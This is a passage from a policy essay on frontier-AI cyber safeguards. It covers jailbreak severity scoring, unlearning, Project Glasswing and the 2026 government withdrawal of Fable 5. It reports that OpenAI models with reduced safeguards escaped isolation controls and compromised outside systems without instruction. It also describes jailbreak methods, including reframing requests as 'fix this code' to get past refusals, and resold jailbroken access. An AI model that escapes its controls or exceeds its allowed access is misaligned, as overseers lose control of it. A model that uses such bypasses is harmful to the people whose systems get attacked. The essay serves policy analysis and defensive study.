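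A larger safety margin blocks more legitimate work. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 security requests are harmful. A lenient setting might stop 90 of them and block 200 legitimate requests, while a strict one might stop 99 and block 2,000. The strict setting would then stop nine more harmful requests and block 1,800 more legitimate ones. That would be worthwhile if each of the nine could have led to a power grid being shut down, but not if free tools would have given the same answers.

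A block rate means little without the rate of mistaken blocks, which Anthropic did not give for its June classifier. Outside testers have started to measure both. Artificial Analysis combines four public evaluations with its own test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks.

### Restricting and watching users

If a classifier can't identify who is asking, the developer can check its customers in advance. Anthropic did this in June by releasing one underlying model in two forms. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners.

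Vetting is harder to test than a filter, because a developer can't run thousands of trial applicants through it. It can fail if a partner's employee misuses the model or someone steals a login. It also doesn't control what the model does inside the developer's own company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cyber tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

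In account monitoring, the developer looks for signs of misuse across a user's conversations and can suspend the account. Suspension usually comes after the model has answered something. That may be soon enough to interrupt a cyberattack that takes days, but it is too late if one answer contains the missing step in making a toxin. A fair test of monitoring is to have people attack the model without warning the monitoring staff.

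Monitoring also depends on the account holder being the person who uses the model. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot sold to cybercriminals on the open web. Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. Grok's developer would presumably see the reseller's traffic but not the customers behind it, and the reseller could open a new account if the developer closed one.

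### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the capability itself from a finished model. The developer trains the model to do badly on a chosen subject, such as handling dangerous viruses, while keeping its performance on everything else. Testers check that the model now fails questions on the subject, then train it a little more to see whether the knowledge comes back.

In 2025, a capability that unlearning was meant to remove from a model usually came back with further training. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that they could undo the best available unlearning methods within 16 training steps, each of which adjusts the model on one small batch of examples. A model that had lost the knowledge would have needed much longer to relearn it, so the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than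 removed it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a partial solution to this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a new model to imitate the answers of one that had been through unlearning, and it learned the behaviour but not the knowledge still hidden in the original. On small language and arithmetic tasks, restoring the removed capability was as hard in their strongest version as in a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material. Their method used 60% to 80% as much computing power as training from scratch, which for a leading model would be enormously expensive as a response to one finding.

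Unlearning is more useful for a closed model, whose users can't retrain it freely, than for one that anyone can download. It also suits narrow facts, such as the details of one pathogen, better than general skills such as finding software flaws. Developers can avoid having to hide dangerous material later by leaving it out of the training data, but they have to leave it out before anyone tests the model.

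### Project Glasswing

A developer can help repair the systems a model could attack instead of changing the model. Anthropic tried this on a large scale with Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill had jumped without any training aimed at hacking. On 7 April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, its programme of restricted access to the model.

Anthropic feared that similar models would soon reach people with no interest in using them safely. OpenAI later described the time before that happens as a "defender's window". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Simon Willison, a software developer outside Anthropic, accepted the case for caution (Willison, 2026).

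Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists the launch partners: the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more would join.

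Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* gives examples. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than human testers produce. Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan of version 148. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 serious flaws.

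Repairs depended on who owned the code. Mozilla controls Firefox, pays engineers to maintain it and sends updates straight to users. Many open-source projects rely on volunteers, who can't do ten times as much work when a model finds ten times as many bugs. By November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. In May, the company had already said that checking, reporting and patching flaws now limited progress more than finding them did.

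Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a "fantastic PR move", pointed out that almost none of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He was right about the patches. Anthropic couldn't describe unpatched flaws without endangering the software's users, but its running count of reported and patched flaws partly addresses his complaint about trust. Mozilla's result is some evidence against his claim about the model, though it compares Mythos Preview only with an older Anthropic model.

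Another criticism, from a paper by Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, is that developers shouldn't decide alone who gets a head start. No company knows what equipment every power station and telephone network uses, so whole sectors may be left unprotected, and a firm with early access gains an advantage over its competitors. The paper calls for public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do in return and in what order they get access. All four of its writers work for Comcast, a telecommunications company that could benefit from such rules. Still, the launch list supports their argument, since it names eleven technology and finance organizations and no hospital or utility. Repairs to Microsoft's and Cisco's products also protect the hospitals that use them, as Anthropic could point out, but they don't protect an infusion pump or a water company's control system.

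The head start lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks. Glasswing was worth doing because it closed many security holes in that time. But as a fix for the capability, it was about as complete as the patching, and the patching of open-source software was not very complete.

### Grading a bypass by severity

None of these remedies is complete, so developers need a rule for deciding how urgently to treat a new bypass and when they have done enough. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A fuller draft, which followed within days, covers only cyber jailbreaks. It rates each from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last.

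Suppose a university researcher spends months finding a bypass that gets a model to attack one hospital scheduling program through one flaw that no other tool can find. The researcher tells only the developer.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The hospital bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have | 4, the maximum, because even experts would gain a lot and the harm could be severe |
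| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets or kinds of attack | 0, because it works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and skill | High, because the model produces a working attack on the first try |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | 0, because finding it took months and the researcher has kept it secret |

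The developer adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The hospital bypass has two zeros, so it should fall short of critical. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as one of Anthropic's examples of a CJS-4.

The developer may raise the provisional level but not lower it. One reason for raising it is that no mitigation is available in the near term, so under the draft a finding with no fix can receive a higher level, but only if the developer chooses to raise it. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already being used to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

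If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers already have makes sense for a flaw that defenders know about and can look for, but less sense for a general hacking skill. Once several companies' models can write the same attacks, jailbreaking one adds little, so the jailbreak's score falls even though nobody is safer. Each developer could truthfully report a minor problem while the combined danger grew.

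Scoring secrecy as zero has a similar weakness. The hospital bypass looks less severe because the researcher has kept quiet, but somebody else may find it next month. The criteria also count how many kinds of attack a technique works on, but not how many companies' models it affects. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which deals with what testers should publish, gives more weight to both problems. It recommends considering an attack's severity, whether it transfers to other models, and whether anyone can patch it.

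Under the Frontier Model Forum's November rating system, which Ferreira described, the hospital bypass would rate high for capability gain and ease of deployment, but low for scope.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with three systems from software security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw soon, and SSVC produces a decision about what to do. Anthropic's draft adds the size of the harm to the likelihood of an attack. A devastating technique that only one researcher knows could therefore get the same total as a mild one that everybody knows, even though the first calls for a quiet warning to hospitals and the second for a routine filter update.

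None of these scores measures the capability itself. A developer can reduce every known bypass to CJS-0 and still have a model that would be extremely dangerous if someone stole it or found a new bypass.

### How much remaining risk to accept

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it relies on several layers of protection. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, which is consistent with Anthropic's view. If the layers fail independently, a classifier that misses one harmful request in 100 and monitoring that misses one in ten would together miss only one in 1,000. But the layers can fail together. For example, a criminal who buys jailbroken access through a reseller gets past the classifier and hides from the monitoring at the same time.

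If some bypasses will always exist, a government that treated each one as unacceptable would have to keep every leading model off the market. That would also take the models away from defenders, while people abroad could still use foreign ones. Anthropic wants an agreed severity scale partly so that officials have a standard for when to act. The company had an obvious interest in this, having published the proposal the day the government lifted export controls on its models.

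The opposing view is that companies shouldn't judge how much danger other people have to live with. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that each developer decides for itself which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would have federal agencies publish hazard levels within six months and set the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a narrower objection, that developers grade jailbreak reports by rubrics outsiders can't see.

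Some risk would remain under the proposal, since even a laboratory with the strictest biosafety rating can have an accident. The proposal differs from Anthropic's position mainly on who should set the limit. Its argument on that point is stronger, because the developer earns the money from a release while hospitals and their patients bear much of the risk.

*AI Security Leaderboard* defines FAR.AI's Minimal Standard as requiring that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds it covers can reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A government could adopt the standard as a limit fairly soon because it relies on defences already in use. However, a skilled attacker with a few months to spare could still get past the defences of a model that meets it.

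A government could reasonably accept that remaining risk for hacking, because defenders can patch the software and recover from most attacks. It shouldn't accept it for a model that could help a novice start an epidemic, because one success could kill a great many people. The developer should keep that capability away from the general public until skilled testers, given plenty of time and full access to the safeguards, have failed to reach it. That result holds only for the model and the attacks they tested, so the developer should have the tests repeated whenever the model changes or new attacks appear.

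## Government power to withdraw a model

A government may want to take a model off the market if it thinks the developer has accepted too much risk. The US government first did this in June 2026, when it caused Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. Congress had never passed a law for withdrawing AI models, so officials used export controls, which normally govern what American companies may send abroad.

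### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave vetted defenders Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. American and British government testers had already attacked Fable 5's safeguards. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

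Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

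Researchers at Amazon began testing Fable 5 as soon as it was public. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts that tested the patches, which they did by hand and in several steps.

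Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could locate weak points by asking a model to fix code, since the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Accounts differ on how this result reached the government. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the bypass during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking skills of every leading model. A Politico report, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), quotes a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback.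 According to Axios, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning.

Several of these accounts could be true at once, since a large company can speak to a government through more than one person. But it matters whether officials asked Amazon for the finding or Amazon volunteered it, taking a complaint over the developer's head. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations.

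Senior officials met on Friday morning to decide what to do. They had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to the Politico report. The two sides disagree about the next few hours. A White House official said the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to work with it and used export controls as a last resort. A person close to Anthropic said officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat, and never asked it to work with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on three calls that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. He didn't promise to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

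The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about ten o'clock.

### How the models came back

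Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove says there were more than 100, including federal agencies. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

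By then Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The order had been based on the weakness of the old safeguards, but according to Anthropic, government specialists at CAISI tested both the old and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

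Anthropic had also given the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration. It named eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest models.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the report and a few subscriptions could repeat the test. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also notes that, by all accounts, the capabilities Amazon described were not cutting-edge. The test is good evidence that this bypass gave attackers very little, but weaker evidence about officials' fear that somebody would soon find a better bypass.

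*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions Lutnick attached to the models' return: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised to notify officials of significant bypasses, give them early access to models and safeguards, and set aside computing power for government tests. It also proposed the severity criteria for jailbreaks that the industry has since been developing.

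### The arguments on each side

David Sacks, a White House adviser who had opposed most AI regulation, presented the administration's case the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's full hacking skills. Sacks wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

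Anthropic's own warnings strengthened this argument. The company had held back Mythos Preview in April because of the damage it might do, and officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb. A treasury secretary would have some reason to be puzzled if, after two months of such warnings, he was told that a bypass was not much to worry about.

Officials also gave other reasons for the order, and each would need a different remedy. One official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White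 House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass. A better filter on Fable 5 would satisfy Sacks, but it would not stop an intruder who already had access to Mythos, and it would do little to harden government networks.

The suspension of Mythos 5 is especially hard to explain by the bypass, because Mythos 5's vetted users already had a version with fewer safeguards and did not need Amazon's technique. Concern about China, or a wish to gain time for defenders, fits that half of the order better.

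On the evening of the order, Anthropic argued that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already public. No tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release anything. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

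Moussouris went further than Anthropic, arguing that Amazon hadn't found a bypass at all, because finding, fixing and testing flaws is what defenders most need a model to do. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. Anthropic then blocked it in over 99% of cases, so she was wrong if she meant that no filter could catch it. But she was right that blocking it would make the model less useful, because programmers now run into false alarms.

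Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. He told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, that the order set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. The letter also argued that models in Mythos's class are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This is awkward for Anthropic, which the letter defended, because the company maintains that Mythos 5 does both better than any other model.

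The published evidence on the bypass favours Anthropic, but the NSA's assessment is secret and may contain evidence that would change that conclusion. Anthropic also handled Friday badly, if the administration's account is even partly accurate. A developer can offer to block a finding while still arguing that it is trivial, and Anthropic did build the filter in less than three weeks. It is unclear whether such an offer would have satisfied officials who wanted the model down within 90 minutes.

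### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had sent many such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

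Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The legal dispute is whether a model "releases" technology when it answers a question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that it does. Users never see the model's parameters, design or source code, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government would likely respond by pointing to distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation alone shouldn't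 turn every answer into an export.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that, according to three official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of software is not an export. It also notes that a bill pending in Congress would give the department the power it seemed to assume it already had. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign national, including Canadians.

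Some lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought its claim of authority was at least plausible, because an answer that explains how to carry out a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. That reading would support blocking such answers. To justify blocking all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop them, which the two sides disagreed about.

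No court settled the question, so the government can still use the power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary testing scheme in the June executive order (S&P Global, 2026). OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order.

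Kessler also testified that the order had not gone through interagency review, which he said the law didn't require. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that was CAISI's function. He didn't say what CAISI had concluded before 12 June, and the government has never published an assessment.

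### Lessons for whoever finds the next bypass

Amazon could start this process but couldn't control how the government responded. Jassy reportedly stressed that his concern covered every leading developer's models, but the government acted against only one developer. A finder who wants officials to see a result in proportion has to run the same prompts on older and rival models and report the results in writing. Amazon's researchers had tried Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. If they had also shown that a model as small as Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit demonstration, officials would have known this on Thursday night, before Anthropic published it on 30 June.

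Amazon's position also made its motives hard to judge. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic by Herrera and Nolan's count, and it supplies much of the company's computing power and resells its models. It was one of the first partners in Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) credits Anthropic with more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. But Amazon also develops and sells its own Nova AI models, which compete with Claude. An observer could see its report as sabotage of a rival or as a sign that it was worried enough to report a product it partly owned, but could not prove either.

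The companies best equipped to find flaws in a leading model often compete with its developer, so a conflict of interest like this is no reason to ignore a report. But the finder should declare its interests on the first page, and somebody neutral should repeat the test before anyone acts. CAISI had the staff, an agreement with Anthropic and recent experience of attacking the same safeguards. The test consisted largely of typing "fix this code", so repeating it would probably have taken CAISI a day or two.

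The developer and the government should also get the same document. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. It therefore had to defend its most valuable product while partly guessing at the evidence against it. Amazon could have prevented this by sending both parties the same text and telling each that the other had it. Anthropic also had at most two days to fix the bypass quietly, because Fable 5 came out on Tuesday and officials knew of the bypass on Thursday.

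Smaller finders may become less willing to report to the government. One Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched". A university researcher who sees hundreds of millions of people lose access to a product because of a modest bug report may decide to say nothing next time, or to tell only the developer, even when the government needs to know.

### How recalls work for ordinary products

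Anthropic called the order a recall, a useful comparison because the United States has decades of experience taking dangerous products off the market. The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees recalls of household goods, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) those of cars, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) those of medical devices. Companies carry out nearly all recalls voluntarily, but they negotiate knowing that the agency can order one.

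| | Duty to report | What the government has to show | Maker's chance to answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers, within 24 hours of learning of a likely serious hazard | A substantial risk of injury | Formal hearing before a recall order | Repair, replacement or refund |
| Cars | Makers, within five working days of identifying a safety defect | A defect that creates an unreasonable risk | Sees the agency's evidence and answers it before the final decision, and can then go to court | Free repair, replacement or refund |
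| Medical devices | Makers, usually within 30 days of learning of a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Hearing within ten days after an order to stop distribution | End of sales and use, then correction or removal |
| June 2026 order | None | An "unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence | Telephone calls the same day | None stated |

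The duty on retailers offers another way to view Amazon's conduct. A shop that learns that a heater it sells may catch fire has to tell the Commission, even if it also sells its own brand of heater. Lawmakers evidently preferred a report from a seller with mixed motives to no report. If AI law had the same rule, a cloud company that resold a model would have had to report a serious bypass, so nobody would have needed to question its motives for doing so.

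Companies often dispute a hazard at first, as Anthropic did. In April 2021 the Commission warned families about Peloton's Tread+ treadmill after reports that it had pulled children underneath and killed one. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading. Less than three weeks later it recalled about 125,000 machines, and its chief executive said the first response had been a mistake. The Commission could cite a public record of injuries, which made Peloton's position hard to defend, but nobody had reported an injury from Fable 5, and the government published no other evidence.

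Car recalls are the closest match to what Anthropic eventually did, because manufacturers now carry out some of them by software update. NHTSA spent more than two years investigating crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and whether the system did enough to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars by sending them new software with more warnings. Tesla told the agency it disagreed with the analysis but would do the recall anyway. Owners kept driving in the meantime. The following April NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the remedy worked, because cars with the new software were still crashing.

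In that case, the maker fixed the product without conceding the argument, and the regulator later checked the repair against what happened on the road. The Fable 5 episode would have benefited from both. CAISI tested Anthropic's new classifier, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of the result, and no agency has said whether it will test the classifier again as attackers adapt.

The rule for medical devices is the best template for withdrawing an AI model in an emergency. When the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death, it orders the maker to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The maker gets an informal hearing within ten days, and the FDA can turn the order into a recall only after that hearing. The FDA also cannot recall a device from hospitals if removing it would endanger health more than leaving it there, as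 might be the case with a faulty ventilator when no other is available.

### The European Union's power over models

Since August 2026, two months too late for use in the Fable 5 dispute, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act expressly allows the Commission to ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

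Suppose that a model on sale in Europe turns out to guide novices through making a toxin.

1. A panel of independent scientists can send a formal alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. The Office can demand documents and test the model itself, or appoint outside experts to do so, through the developer's ordinary interface or with deeper access.
3. It can open a structured dialogue, in which the developer may offer its own remedy. If the Commission accepts the offer, it can make it legally binding and close the matter.
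4. If not, the Commission can request measures, up to withdrawal. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to answer first. In an emergency the Commission can act at once and hear the developer afterwards.

If Anthropic's dispute had taken this course, the new classifier could have become a binding commitment in the third step without anyone losing access. Oddly, the Act sets a looser condition for withdrawal than for safeguards, even though withdrawal is the graver measure. Before the Commission asks for safeguards against a risk to the whole Union, its evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For withdrawal, the text requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for withdrawal as for safeguards.

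The Commission's power also applies only within the European market. The American order, by contrast, cut off access to Fable 5 for Europeans, who had no say in it. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for European sovereignty in AI.

### Three proposals in Congress

Three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models were before Congress at the start of December 2026, and none is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

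| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for developers when a model takes unintended actions against third parties |

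Requiring approval before release would have solved less of the problem in June than it seems. Anthropic showed Fable 5 to the government before the launch, and officials raised no objection, according to the company's side. They changed their minds within three days because of something a third party found. New bypasses will turn up after any approval, so an approval system also needs rules for withdrawal, just as the FDA both licenses devices and recalls them.

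The SAFE AI Act deals more directly with the weakest part of the June process. An evaluator already inside Anthropic, with full access to the model and its filters, could have repeated Amazon's test the same evening and told officials in writing what the result meant. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a model without a binding federal standard to measure it against, making it harder for developers to predict when it would do so.

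### Which recall rules suit an AI model

The June order lacked most of what makes an ordinary recall tolerable to the company. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick questions about these gaps, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evidence and whether other models on the market had the same capability. They also asked whether the department had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to get the controls lifted. In a recall, NHTSA must give the carmaker the information behind its initial decision and publish a notice of that decision. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern, and the public read it only because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

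The order also had no independent check. This mattered more than usual because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk. Sacks insisted that the two disputes were unrelated, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly treated the order as proof that he had been right about the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) records that a judge struck down one of the Pentagon's designations in August, partly for violating Anthropic's right to free speech, and that an appeals court upheld another in September. With that history, even a well-founded order would have looked like revenge to many people. In Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*, Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the government must be able to block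 a model in extraordinary situations, but that such decisions need protection from impulse and favouritism.

Investors and other governments also have a stake in predictability. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the reversals confused markets without improving security. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the Biden administration's AI rules had been flawed but at least predictable.

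Some parts of recall law wouldn't work for AI models if Congress copied them unchanged. Car recall law depends on whether a product has a defect, and a model that explains virology well doesn't have one. The FDA's standard, a reasonable probability of serious harm, works better because it doesn't require the product to be faulty. Regulators also usually build their case from injuries, complaints and broken parts, but a model that could help start an epidemic has to be withdrawn before anyone is hurt. The evidence would therefore have to come from tests, and the law would have to specify which tests count and who may run them.

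The usual remedies, repair and refund, don't fit well either. Developers can more or less repair a bypass but not a capability, and a refund doesn't help when the likely victims aren't the customers. The remedy for a capability has to be restricted access with a stated condition for ending it, such as a date by which DNA suppliers will have improved their screening. The official who wanted Mythos locked down until government networks were ready was proposing roughly this. That was the most sensible reason anyone gave for the order, but it never became a published condition with a deadline.

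Public notice needs the most care. A recall notice for a heater describes the exact fault so that owners can unplug it, but the same detail about a model would show attackers how to prompt it to do harm. The developer should get the full evidence, through staff with security clearances if necessary, while the public gets the name of the model, the kind of danger and the legal basis for the order.

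A developer can recall a closed model faster and more completely than a carmaker can recall a car. Many owners never bring a recalled car in for repair, whereas Anthropic switched off every copy of Fable 5 in a few hours. But such a fast shutdown gives users no time to prepare. Drivers can usually keep using a recalled car until a part arrives, while hospitals and banks that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own networks lost it overnight, and most didn't get it back for at least two weeks.

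An emergency power for AI could follow the FDA's timetable. One named official would issue the order in writing and give the developer the evidence the same day. CAISI would repeat the test within, say, 72 hours. The developer would get a hearing before someone outside the agency within ten days, after which the order would lapse unless the government had shown a reasonable probability of serious harm. Vetted defenders would keep their access unless they were the source of the risk. Under those rules the government could still have taken Fable 5 down on 12 June, but it would have had to defend the decision by 22 June, at a hearing that could consider the results from Haiku 4.5.

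## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because every copy ran on computers it controlled. Other people have their own copies of an open-weight model's weights (the trained parameters), and a recall order can't remove those copies.

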